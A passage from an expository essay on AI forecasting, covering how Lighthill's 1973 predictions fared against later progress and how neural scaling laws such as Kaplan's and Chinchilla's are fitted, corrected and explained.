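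McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled another exchange, which he said the BBC had cut. He had told Lighthill, an expert on fluids, that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and expected this to persuade him. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The story rests on McCarthy's memory, and he also dated the debate to 1974 rather than 1973.

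McCarthy was surely right that 25 years is a short time for a difficult science. But more time would not overcome the combinatorial explosion without different methods, and in 1973 nobody could say when researchers would find them.

### How the forecasts turned out

Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. Several of his judgements on particular subjects described the state of the art in 1972 rather than giving dated forecasts, but he plainly expected most of the difficulties to last. Lam, a former civil servant who was more sympathetic to Lighthill than most AI researchers were, checked these judgements one by one in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990).

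| Subject | Lighthill in 1972 | Lam in 1990 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Mainly true, with exceptions such as checking signatures | Neural networks trained on labelled images read cheques in the 1990s |
| Ordinary speech | Large spending "wholly wasted" | No product for continuous speech; prototypes reportedly knew 2,000 words | Statistical models trained on recordings made dictation a consumer product by 1997; neural networks later replaced them |
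| Translation | Poor prospects for a versatile commercial program | Better than Lighthill expected, but people had to edit the results | Programs trained on existing translations overtook hand-written rules |
| Chess | County club standard | Specialised processors and search methods had greatly increased depth of play | A machine beat the world champion in 1997 |
| General learning systems with large knowledge bases | Unrealistic before 2000 | Successes still confined to narrow subjects | Large neural networks trained on text, from about 2020 |

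Scientists had written to Lighthill predicting an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He was right to distrust these predictions, and he correctly forecast that specialised programs would do better than general ones for the next two decades.

Lam dismissed the idea that these forecasts came true only because the report had discouraged the research, since AI research was going on around the world. Michie (1990) replied in *Comments on Martin Lam's article* that Britain had done a substantial share of the best work and that many of its researchers had been forced abroad. His reply matters a great deal in judging the report's effect on Britain but less in judging the forecasts, because American and Japanese laboratories didn't build a general learning system before 2000 either.

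Translation had already improved by 1990 with little use of machine learning. The European Commission was using Systran, a program that relied on large dictionaries of words in context. It usually conveyed the meaning of official documents, though it once translated "satellite channel" for Lam as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 with very fast search and a scoring formula designed by people. Lighthill's description of where a chess program gets its intelligence fits Deep Blue quite well. His arithmetic also remained correct, but the exponential growth of the search did not rule out success, because looking a few half-moves further ahead made play much stronger and engineers could build machines fast enough to do it.

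Programs that learned from examples came to recognise handwriting and speech, and eventually to translate. Lighthill had thought the combinatorial explosion would confine this approach to tiny vocabularies. Speech recognition shows why it didn't. A vocabulary of 2,000 words allows about $10^{33}$ sequences of ten words, and no program could learn each one separately. A simple statistical recogniser learns what each word sounds like and how likely it is to follow any given word. There are only 4 million ordered pairs of words, and the program can use the same estimates in every sentence.

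It doesn't have to examine all the sequences when it listens, either. At each position, it keeps only the most probable sequence ending in each of the 2,000 words and discards the rest. For a ten-word sentence, this takes about 36 million comparisons:

$$9 \times 2{,}000^2 = 3.6 \times 10^7.$$

The shortcut assumes that only the previous word affects the probability of the next. This is false, but close enough to the truth to be useful, and better models use more context.

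If Lighthill was counting the possible combinations of sounds or words, he was counting the wrong thing, because the number of quantities a learner has to estimate can be far smaller than the number of cases it has to handle. This is true only when the cases have enough in common. A program learning from a list of random answers would have to memorise every one.

### The reassessments of 1990

Lam concluded that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. On the combinatorial explosion, however, he thought programs containing expert knowledge had made the criticism partly out of date. His main example was XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to work out which components a customer's system needed. XCON and a companion program were approaching 20,000 to 30,000 rules and handled more than 30,000 hardware and software components. Lam thought Lighthill had underestimated how far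 specialist knowledge and shortcuts could reduce a search. Computing had also become much cheaper.

But XCON fits one side of Lighthill's dilemma, because it worked on one narrow problem with knowledge that people had supplied. Its size shows that this approach could go further than he had expected, but it offers little evidence that a program could work without people supplying the knowledge. Lam himself noted that programs in the logic language Prolog could still become overloaded when they had to work through many statements.

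He was also reluctant to credit AI with reducing search. He wrote that minimax and alpha-beta pruning were "surely" not part of AI. Michie had listed alpha-beta among the field's achievements in 1973, so their verdicts on the field's progress depended partly on what each counted as AI.

Most of Michie's 1990 article attacks the separation of computing from psychology and the way Flowers had commissioned the survey. The Council had already endorsed a review by its own computing committee that recommended more support for machine intelligence, and Michie thought Lighthill's private report had improperly pushed that review aside. He did not return to combinatorial explosion, but one of his arguments bears on the other half of the dilemma, the need for people to supply the knowledge.

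Michie pointed out that experts often can't explain their own skills. A trained typist can type the alphabet in seconds but may need several minutes to label a blank diagram of the keyboard, and may find some letters only by pretending to type them. A programmer could learn the layout better by watching the typist work than by asking questions. In the same way, a program can infer rules from a record of an expert's decisions. Michie's largest example, a system that the company Brainware built for Siemens, had more than 30,000 rules. He wrote that nobody could feasibly have produced it by interviewing experts.

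This was a partial way out of the dilemma. People no longer had to write the rules, but the program still needed their decisions to learn from, and had to start again with new examples for each subject. Today's language models also depend on people, who wrote most of the text used to train them. But they mostly wrote it for other people to read, and one collection of text covers a huge range of subjects.

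In *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, Karen Sparck Jones and Lam disagreed about a simpler explanation for AI's slow progress, that few people worked on it. Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, noted that her university had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and she found it surprising that such a small field had achieved as much as it had. Lam replied that molecular biology had attracted so many people because it had delivered results.

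McCarthy thought that human-level performance in every domain might take "between 5 years and 500 years". He said researchers still had to identify fundamental conceptual problems, so nobody could say how long solving them would take. Lam agreed that governments should take a longer view than industry, but asked whether that meant "500 years".

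## How loss curves are measured and extrapolated

Forecasting a neural network's loss is a much narrower task than predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers can sometimes predict a network's loss to within a few per cent before they build it.

Researchers train a series of small models that differ in size or amount of training text, and record the loss of each. They then fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. Finally, they train the larger model and compare its loss with the prediction. This comparison matters most because a formula with enough adjustable constants will fit almost any set of points used to choose them. Training the larger model is also the expensive step, so labs rarely repeat it.

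### Handwritten digits at Bell Laboratories

In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues described an early version of this procedure in *Learning Curves*. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and had a new network for reading handwritten digits, which would take three weeks to train on their full database. They could not train every possible design this way, because the number of designs grew in a combinatorial explosion. Choosing a design by its results on a small sample was also risky. In their illustration, the design that does best with 10,000 examples falls behind with more than 15,000.

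Their method tracks two errors. Test error, measured on new digits, falls as the training set grows. Training error, measured on the digits the network learned from, rises, because a larger set is harder to fit. In the simplest version, both approach the same value $a$ at the same rate:

$$E_{\text{test}} = a + \frac{b}{l^{\alpha}}, \qquad E_{\text{train}} = a - \frac{b}{l^{\alpha}},$$

where $l$ is the number of training examples. The sum of the two errors is $2a$, whatever the size of the training set. The difference is $2b/l^{\alpha}$, which makes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes. A few cheap runs therefore give all three constants.

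The group used three measurements on smaller training sets to predict that the new network, trained on all 60,000 digits, would have less than half the old network's test error. They then ran the full three-week training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. The extrapolation covered only about a fivefold increase in training data, but the group relied on it to decide how to use the laboratory's computers.

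### Error and data in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested whether such curves were common. They shuffled each training set and took samples that roughly doubled in size, often starting from 0.1% of the data or less. For each sample, they searched for the model size and training settings that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. The project used about 50 years of GPU time.

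Error followed a power law in every field they tried, but the exponents varied widely.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 51% lower |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% lower |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% lower |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% lower |
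| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 14% lower |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the measures differ. Even for the same image models, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488 when an answer counted as right if it was among the top five guesses. Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, with which the same improvement would have taken much less additional data.

Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. Three quite different word-prediction networks had exponents within about 1% of each other. That result may not generalise, because all three were recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. The comparison did not include the transformer, whose advantage over recurrent networks seems to grow with compute.

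Hestness and colleagues found that models trained on very little data did no better than guessing, and that error followed a power law only once there was more data. They expected each curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error, though none of their real applications reached that point. Some of their largest language models had errors above the power-law line, but adjusting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each step) usually closed much of the gap. An apparent bend in a curve can therefore come from poor tuning of the largest runs.

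These curves related error to data, with the best model size found by trial at each point. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) objected that the curves could not be used to predict the error of a particular model. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) presented a formula that combines model size and data, and reported that it extrapolated well on image and language tasks.

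### Kaplan's power laws for language

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the range enormously. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was then working with OpenAI. The group trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights, that training sets) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted three power laws:

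$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the compute. $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are fitted constants that depend on details such as tokenization. Each law holds only when the other inputs aren't limiting performance. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and using ten times the compute, if it is allocated well, multiplies it by 0.89. The compute law covered eight orders of magnitude.

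One estimate in this work became standard. To process a token, a transformer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The shape of the network had little effect on loss, so a single number could be used for size. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. Only networks with extreme shapes or a single layer clearly departed from the trend.

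The three formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so they predict that loss will eventually approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't be right, because natural text is never fully predictable. They saw no flattening in their own data, but they estimated where their laws would have to fail.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

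$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the irreducible loss. The next term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the last is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Neither penalty depends on the other input, which is an assumption of the formula.

The group used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For this model the formula gives

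$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16,$$

or about 1.94 before rounding the terms. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute in a different way.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for model size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
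| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

By this calculation, Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Making the model four times smaller raises the predicted loss by 0.03, but using the freed compute to train on more text lowers it by 0.09.

### Choosing a size at equal compute

Hoffmann and colleagues also found the best model size without using this formula. They fixed nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. At the largest budget, for example, a lab can train 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens or 10 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Plotting loss against size at a fixed budget gives a valley, because loss rises when the model is too small to make full use of its text or so large that the budget allows too little text.

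They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then plotted the best model size against the compute budget $C$ on logarithmic axes. The points lay near a line, with the best size growing as $C^{0.49}$ and the best amount of text as $C^{0.51}$. A separate method, which took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training runs, gave exponents of 0.50 for both. The formula gave 0.46 for size and 0.54 for text. All three results imply that a developer with more compute should increase model size and text in about equal proportion.

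This contradicted Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under their exponent and about 32 times larger under an exponent of 0.5. Developers had largely followed the earlier advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each, although the models ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters.

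Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest in the equal-compute experiments. Extrapolated that far, the three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and the group trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large public collection of text, and scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

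Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, so not all of its advantage came from the allocation, and its larger training set might have contained some of the test text. A smaller comparison, at $10^{21}$ FLOP, is cleaner. For that budget, Kaplan's rule gave 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann's group trained a model close to each size, with the same proportions, and the smaller one reached the lower loss.

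### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's group to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the final loss. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made the losses for short training runs higher than they needed to be. Most of the models Kaplan's group trained were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

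*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested the explanation by copying Kaplan's set-up and then changing one thing at a time. The copy came close to reproducing the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's group had found before correcting for batch size. A large part of the discrepancy came from the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's lasted about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens, so its training would have ended before the warm-up did.

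This handicap favoured even smaller models trained for longer at small budgets. The best size at those budgets therefore looked too small, and the line from there to the large budgets looked too steep. Shortening the warm-up, tuning the learning rate and batch size for each model, and counting the compute used by the network's last layer brought the results into line with Hoffmann's. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the loss but wasn't needed to resolve the disagreement.

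*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, because the trend was cleaner without them. In their smallest networks, this table held most of the parameters. A network with 2 layers, each 128 units wide, has 6.4 million parameters in the table and about 390,000 elsewhere. In their 48-layer network, the table holds about 5% of the total.

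Between those two networks, the total number of parameters grows about 230-fold, while the number Kaplan's group counted grows 3,750-fold. If the best amount of text grows in proportion to the total, as Hoffmann's exponents imply, leaving out the embeddings raises the measured exponent from 0.5 to about 0.60. The counting method would therefore explain a good part of the disagreement even if the groups had trained identical models.

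Both explanations mainly concern small models, whose peculiarities changed the slope of a line that developers then extended to models hundreds of times larger. Kaplan's data points fit their power law very well, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the problem.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants in the Chinchilla formula. They had no access to the original measurements, so they recovered data for 245 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale limited the accuracy of the loss values to about 0.01. After leaving out five outliers, they obtained $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

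Part of the difference came from rounding. The paper printed the exponent for text as 0.28, but the original value was 0.2849, and the rounding inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other cause was that Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. Members of the original team confirmed this.

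The same fault explains why the paper reported an implausibly narrow range for the model size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

For the Chinchilla model, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94, a difference of less than 2%. But the correction lowers the reducible part of that loss from 0.25 to 0.16, so a developer using the original constants would have expected about 50% more improvement from further scaling.

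The errors also affected the advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training text. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter should leave the loss unchanged. This happens when $\alpha$ times the size penalty equals $\beta$ times the text penalty. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046 for these products, so by this formula the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. The constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team used 20. The corrected constants give about 0.028 for both products, so the formula agrees with the equal-compute experiments and with the model DeepMind built.

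*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures the inefficiency of a poor allocation by calculating how much compute the better split would need to reach the same loss. With the corrected constants, the better split would need about half the compute DeepMind used for Gopher.

### Predicting runs nobody has done

Chinchilla tested a recommended size more than a predicted loss. OpenAI tested a predicted loss in 2023, when it described GPT-4 in a technical report. It fitted a power law with an irreducible term,

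$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c,$$

to models trained with the same method and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the final figure fell very close to the curve.

This is strong evidence because the forecast covered such a wide range of compute. Over a ten-thousandfold increase, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by about 10%. Still, it is one result from one company, which published a chart without the underlying compute figures. Labs also have less reason to publish forecasts that failed.

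Researchers can test extrapolation without training new models by hiding the largest runs in an existing set and predicting them from the rest. Bryant and Liu (2026) did this in *Practical Scaling Laws* with five published collections of language-model runs, hiding roughly the 10% that used the most compute. The Chinchilla formula, refitted to the remaining runs in each collection, typically missed by 2.3% on Hoffmann's own runs and by 2.2% on a large modern collection. It missed by more than 9% on two others, one of which contained repeated training text, while the other used a learning-rate schedule like Kaplan's.

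On a loss of 2, an error of 2.3% is 0.046, which is nearly all of Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher and more than a quarter of the reducible loss that the corrected formula gives for Chinchilla. An error looks small as a percentage of total loss because most of the total is an irreducible floor that hardly anyone disputes.

All these forecasts are for loss averaged over a lot of text. Scores on individual tests follow less regular trends, and Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that some stall or get worse as models grow.

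### How fits are made and go wrong today

Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (June 2026) described scaling laws as essentially about how to divide compute between model size and data. Hoffmann's methods are still the usual way to choose that division. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), for example, applied the equal-compute method to models that fill in text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. From experiments at nine compute budgets of up to $10^{21}$ FLOP, it concluded that an existing model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, should have had 15 billion parameters and been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The existing model had used about 110 times as much compute as the largest experiment.

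*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual recipe for fitting the full formula. The program compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. It starts from a guess at the five constants and adjusts them until the total penalty stops falling. Since this can end in a poor solution, it repeats the process from each of 4,500 points on a grid and keeps the best result.

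Even a thorough search may not determine the constants precisely. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, $B$ is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, because a larger $B$ combined with a larger $\beta$ gives almost the same losses over the measured range. Predictions within that range are much more certain than the constants, but they become less certain farther outside it.

The equal-compute method avoids fitting all five constants at once, but it fits symmetrical parabolas to valleys that are lopsided unless $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, so a parabola's lowest point can be in the wrong place. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the resulting bias and compares five ways of estimating the exponents. In its tests, the largest error in the exponent for model size was 44% with Hoffmann's formula-fitting method and 34% with the best of the five. If the true exponent is 0.5, a 34%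 error makes the recommended model about three times too large or too small after a thousandfold increase in compute.

Those were the worst cases, and typical errors were smaller. But as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* points out, a lab usually does a scaling study once, so it cannot tell if it got an unlucky fit.

Outsiders often can't check published scaling fits. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling. Forty-five of them fitted power laws, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Besiroglu's group found the Chinchilla errors only because the original chart stored its data points in a form that a computer could read.

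*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of its model also cares about the cost of running it, which grows with the number of parameters. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss with 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take about 30% more compute, but processing each token afterwards would take about half as much. Developers therefore train many small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

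The formula also assumes that every training token is new. Bryant and Liu point out that it predicts the same loss for a trillion fresh tokens as for 100 billion tokens repeated ten times, and that it can't represent a model so large that it memorises its training text and gets worse on new text. They propose a longer formula with separate terms for these effects. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of their 18 tests, although they designed both the formula and many of the experiments. Its constants, like Hoffmann's, apply only to the network design, data and training method that produced the measurements. A lab that changes any of these has to train another series of small models.

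## Why loss falls smoothly, and what each improvement costs

When a lab changes its training recipe, the new loss curve is usually also a power law. Several explanations have been proposed, and they differ mostly in which property of the training data produces this pattern. They all assume that training finds good weights without trying every possible setting. That also needs explaining, because a network has far more possible settings than chess has games.

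### How training avoids enumeration

A network with only a thousand weights, each limited to two values, would have about $10^{301}$ possible settings, and real models have billions of weights. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss instead of comparing settings. A single backward pass through the network computes which way to move every weight. Testing the weights one at a time would take a billion forward passes for a model with a billion weights.

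This works only if the score can improve before the answer is right, as loss can. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2%, its best guess will probably still be wrong, but its loss on that token falls by 0.69, as much as if the probability had risen from 50% to 100%. A resolution program has no comparable measure of how close it is to a contradiction, even after deriving ten thousand clauses.

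Gradient descent could still get stuck at a setting where every small change raises the loss, even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether even a three-unit network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that works on every training problem. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews why gradient descent usually works anyway.

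One idea is that such traps are rare in large networks, because a trap needs the loss to rise in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, a level spot in the thousand-weight network would be a trap about once in $10^{301}$ cases. Real directions aren't independent, so the true odds are very different. But having a huge number of possible directions can help a method that needs only one way down.

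Another idea is that when a network has far more parameters than training examples, its best settings form large connected regions that are easy to reach. Theorists have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss in polynomial time for some of these networks. Language models fit this description poorly. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge a substantial gap between what theorists can prove and what works in practice.

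### The dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a power law from geometry. Suppose a model has to learn the temperature at every point along a road. It divides the road into equal stretches and fits a straight line to the temperature in each. Halving the length of the stretches doubles their number. If the temperature varies smoothly, this cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. The same improvement takes four times as many patches over an area of land, eight times as many in a volume of air, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions.

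A common type of network computes functions made of such straight pieces, and the number of pieces it can adjust independently is roughly its number of parameters, $N$. The width of a piece then shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, and the squared error falls as

$$N^{-4/d}.$$

Reducible loss falls at the same rate, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss in proportion to their square.

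Here $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data varies that matter for the task. It can be far smaller than the number of pixels or letters. A photograph has millions of pixels, but photographs of one object on a turntable vary in only one way. Halving the reducible loss multiplies the number of parameters needed by $2^{d/4}$, which is 2 when $d$ is 4, about a thousand when $d$ is 40, and about 6 million when $d$ is 90.

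Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, which let them choose the dimension. The exponents closely matched $4/d$, but the match was poor for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size corresponds to a dimension of about 53, whereas they measured a dimension of at least 90 inside a trained language model. Under the theory, $4/d$ is only the slowest rate to expect, and data with a simpler structure can allow a faster one, so the language result is consistent with the theory but a weak test of it.

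The theory helps explain why loss keeps falling over such a wide range of model sizes. When the dimension $d$ is large, even a small gain in resolution takes an enormous increase in size, so a model can grow by many orders of magnitude before its loss reaches the floor.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to training data. They used the distance from a new example to the nearest training example, which shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, but found the link between exponent and dimension "less clear" on standard image collections. They also identified a separate regime, in which the model's size is fixed and data is plentiful. There, the part of the loss that more data can still remove comes from the random choice of examples and shrinks as $1/D$.

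### Many skills, learned in order of frequency

Language doesn't look much like a smooth surface. It contains separate facts and skills, such as adding numbers or closing a bracket, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built their explanation on these. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that the $k$th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After a model has learned $n$ skills, its reducible loss comes from the rest:

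$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss falls more slowly with data, as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, because rarer skills appear less often. With $\alpha = 1$, the twentieth most common skill appears a quarter as often as the tenth. Doubling the number of skills learned then halves the reducible loss, but takes twice as many parameters and four times as much text.

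Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Extra bits indicated which task to do, and the frequencies of the tasks followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly, roughly following the predicted power law.

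The evidence from language models is weaker. Loss on a few tokens drops suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues attribute the second pattern to several skills contributing to the same prediction. The theory can accommodate both patterns, which makes it hard to refute. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer work that measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that didn't show in the smooth average.

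The exponents are a stricter test of the theory, which requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. From Hoffmann's original parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and he reported 0.28. But the corrected Chinchilla fit gives a data exponent of 0.37 where the theory predicts 0.26, and Kaplan's data exponent was also larger than his parameter exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers a "domino" pattern, in which each skill is learned only after the one before it and the number of learned skills grows steadily with training. This pattern would make the two exponents equal, as they nearly are in the corrected fit.

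Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, describe training as moving a frontier down a list of patterns ordered from common to rare. The loss is the total frequency of the patterns beyond the frontier. They prove that the exponent for data stays the same if a pattern must be seen several times, rather than once, to be learned. Their experiments used only synthetic data, and both theories assume a power law in the data. That assumption may be unnecessary, because networks trained on random walks through a graph have shown power-law scaling without one.

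### Predicting the exponent from text

That example comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which predicts the exponent for data by measuring how far back in a text a model can usefully look.

The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-c}$. A model can learn from this connection only if it stands out from chance coincidences in the training text, whose strength shrinks as $1/\sqrt{D}$ for $D$ tokens. The longest useful context is therefore proportional to $D^{1/(2c)}$. More context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as $n^{-h}$. Combining the two, reducible loss falls as

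$$D^{-h/(2c)}.$$

TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, has measured values of $c = 0.88$ and $h = 0.325$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, with an uncertainty of 0.025. The exponents measured for transformers trained on growing amounts of each text agreed with the predictions over most of the range.

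For TinyStories, this means that doubling the useful context takes 3.4 times as much text and cuts the reducible loss by 20%. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ contexts of ten tokens, and doubling the length squares that number. A program that separately counted what followed each context would face a combinatorial explosion. The transformer needs only 3.4 times as much text because different contexts have so much in common.

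This is the most impressive of the quantitative tests because Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust the formula to fit the loss curves. They did need trained models to estimate $h$, but several kinds of network gave consistent values. The useful contexts in their tests were only a few tens of tokens long, while commercial models accept 100,000 or more.

Theories that trace the exponent to the data help explain why changing the network often leaves the exponent unchanged. But Lavie and colleagues warn against treating the exponent as universal, because it can also depend on how the network learns and how researchers prepare the data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a data exponent of 0.5 for language. At that rate, halving the part of the loss due to limited text would take 4 times as much text, compared with about 6.5 times at the 0.37 of the corrected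 Chinchilla fit.

### Where the explosion returns

Michaud's 500 tasks were versions of sparse parity. Each example is a string of $n$ random bits, labeled by whether the number of 1s among $k$ of them is odd or even. The learner has to work out which $k$ bits determine the label. If it has found only some of them, even all but one, its predictions are still right only half the time, because each missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0.

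With $n = 30$ and $k = 4$, there are 27,405 possible sets of bits. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples nearly always contain enough information to identify the right one. Finding that set is harder. For a broad class of methods that learn from noisy averages over examples, including the usual forms of gradient descent, the computation required grows at least in proportion to $n^k$.

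Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on problems with $n$ bits, of which only $k$ affected the answer, for $n$ up to 30 and $k$ up to 4. The networks solved them in a number of steps that grew roughly as $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$. With most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. If the steps grow as $n^k$, one more relevant bit among 30 multiplies the work by 30, about as much as searching one half-move deeper does in an exhaustive chess search.

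Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, so the weights on those bits grow steadily while the loss barely moves. None of a million runs solved the problem unusually early, as some would have if the networks had been guessing at random. On larger problems, though, the number of steps grew faster than expected from the small ones.

As with the pigeonhole principle, part of the difficulty comes from the method. If every label is correct, ordinary algebra solves the puzzle in polynomial time. If a small fraction of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that any method needs an amount of computation that grows in roughly this way, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that assumption.

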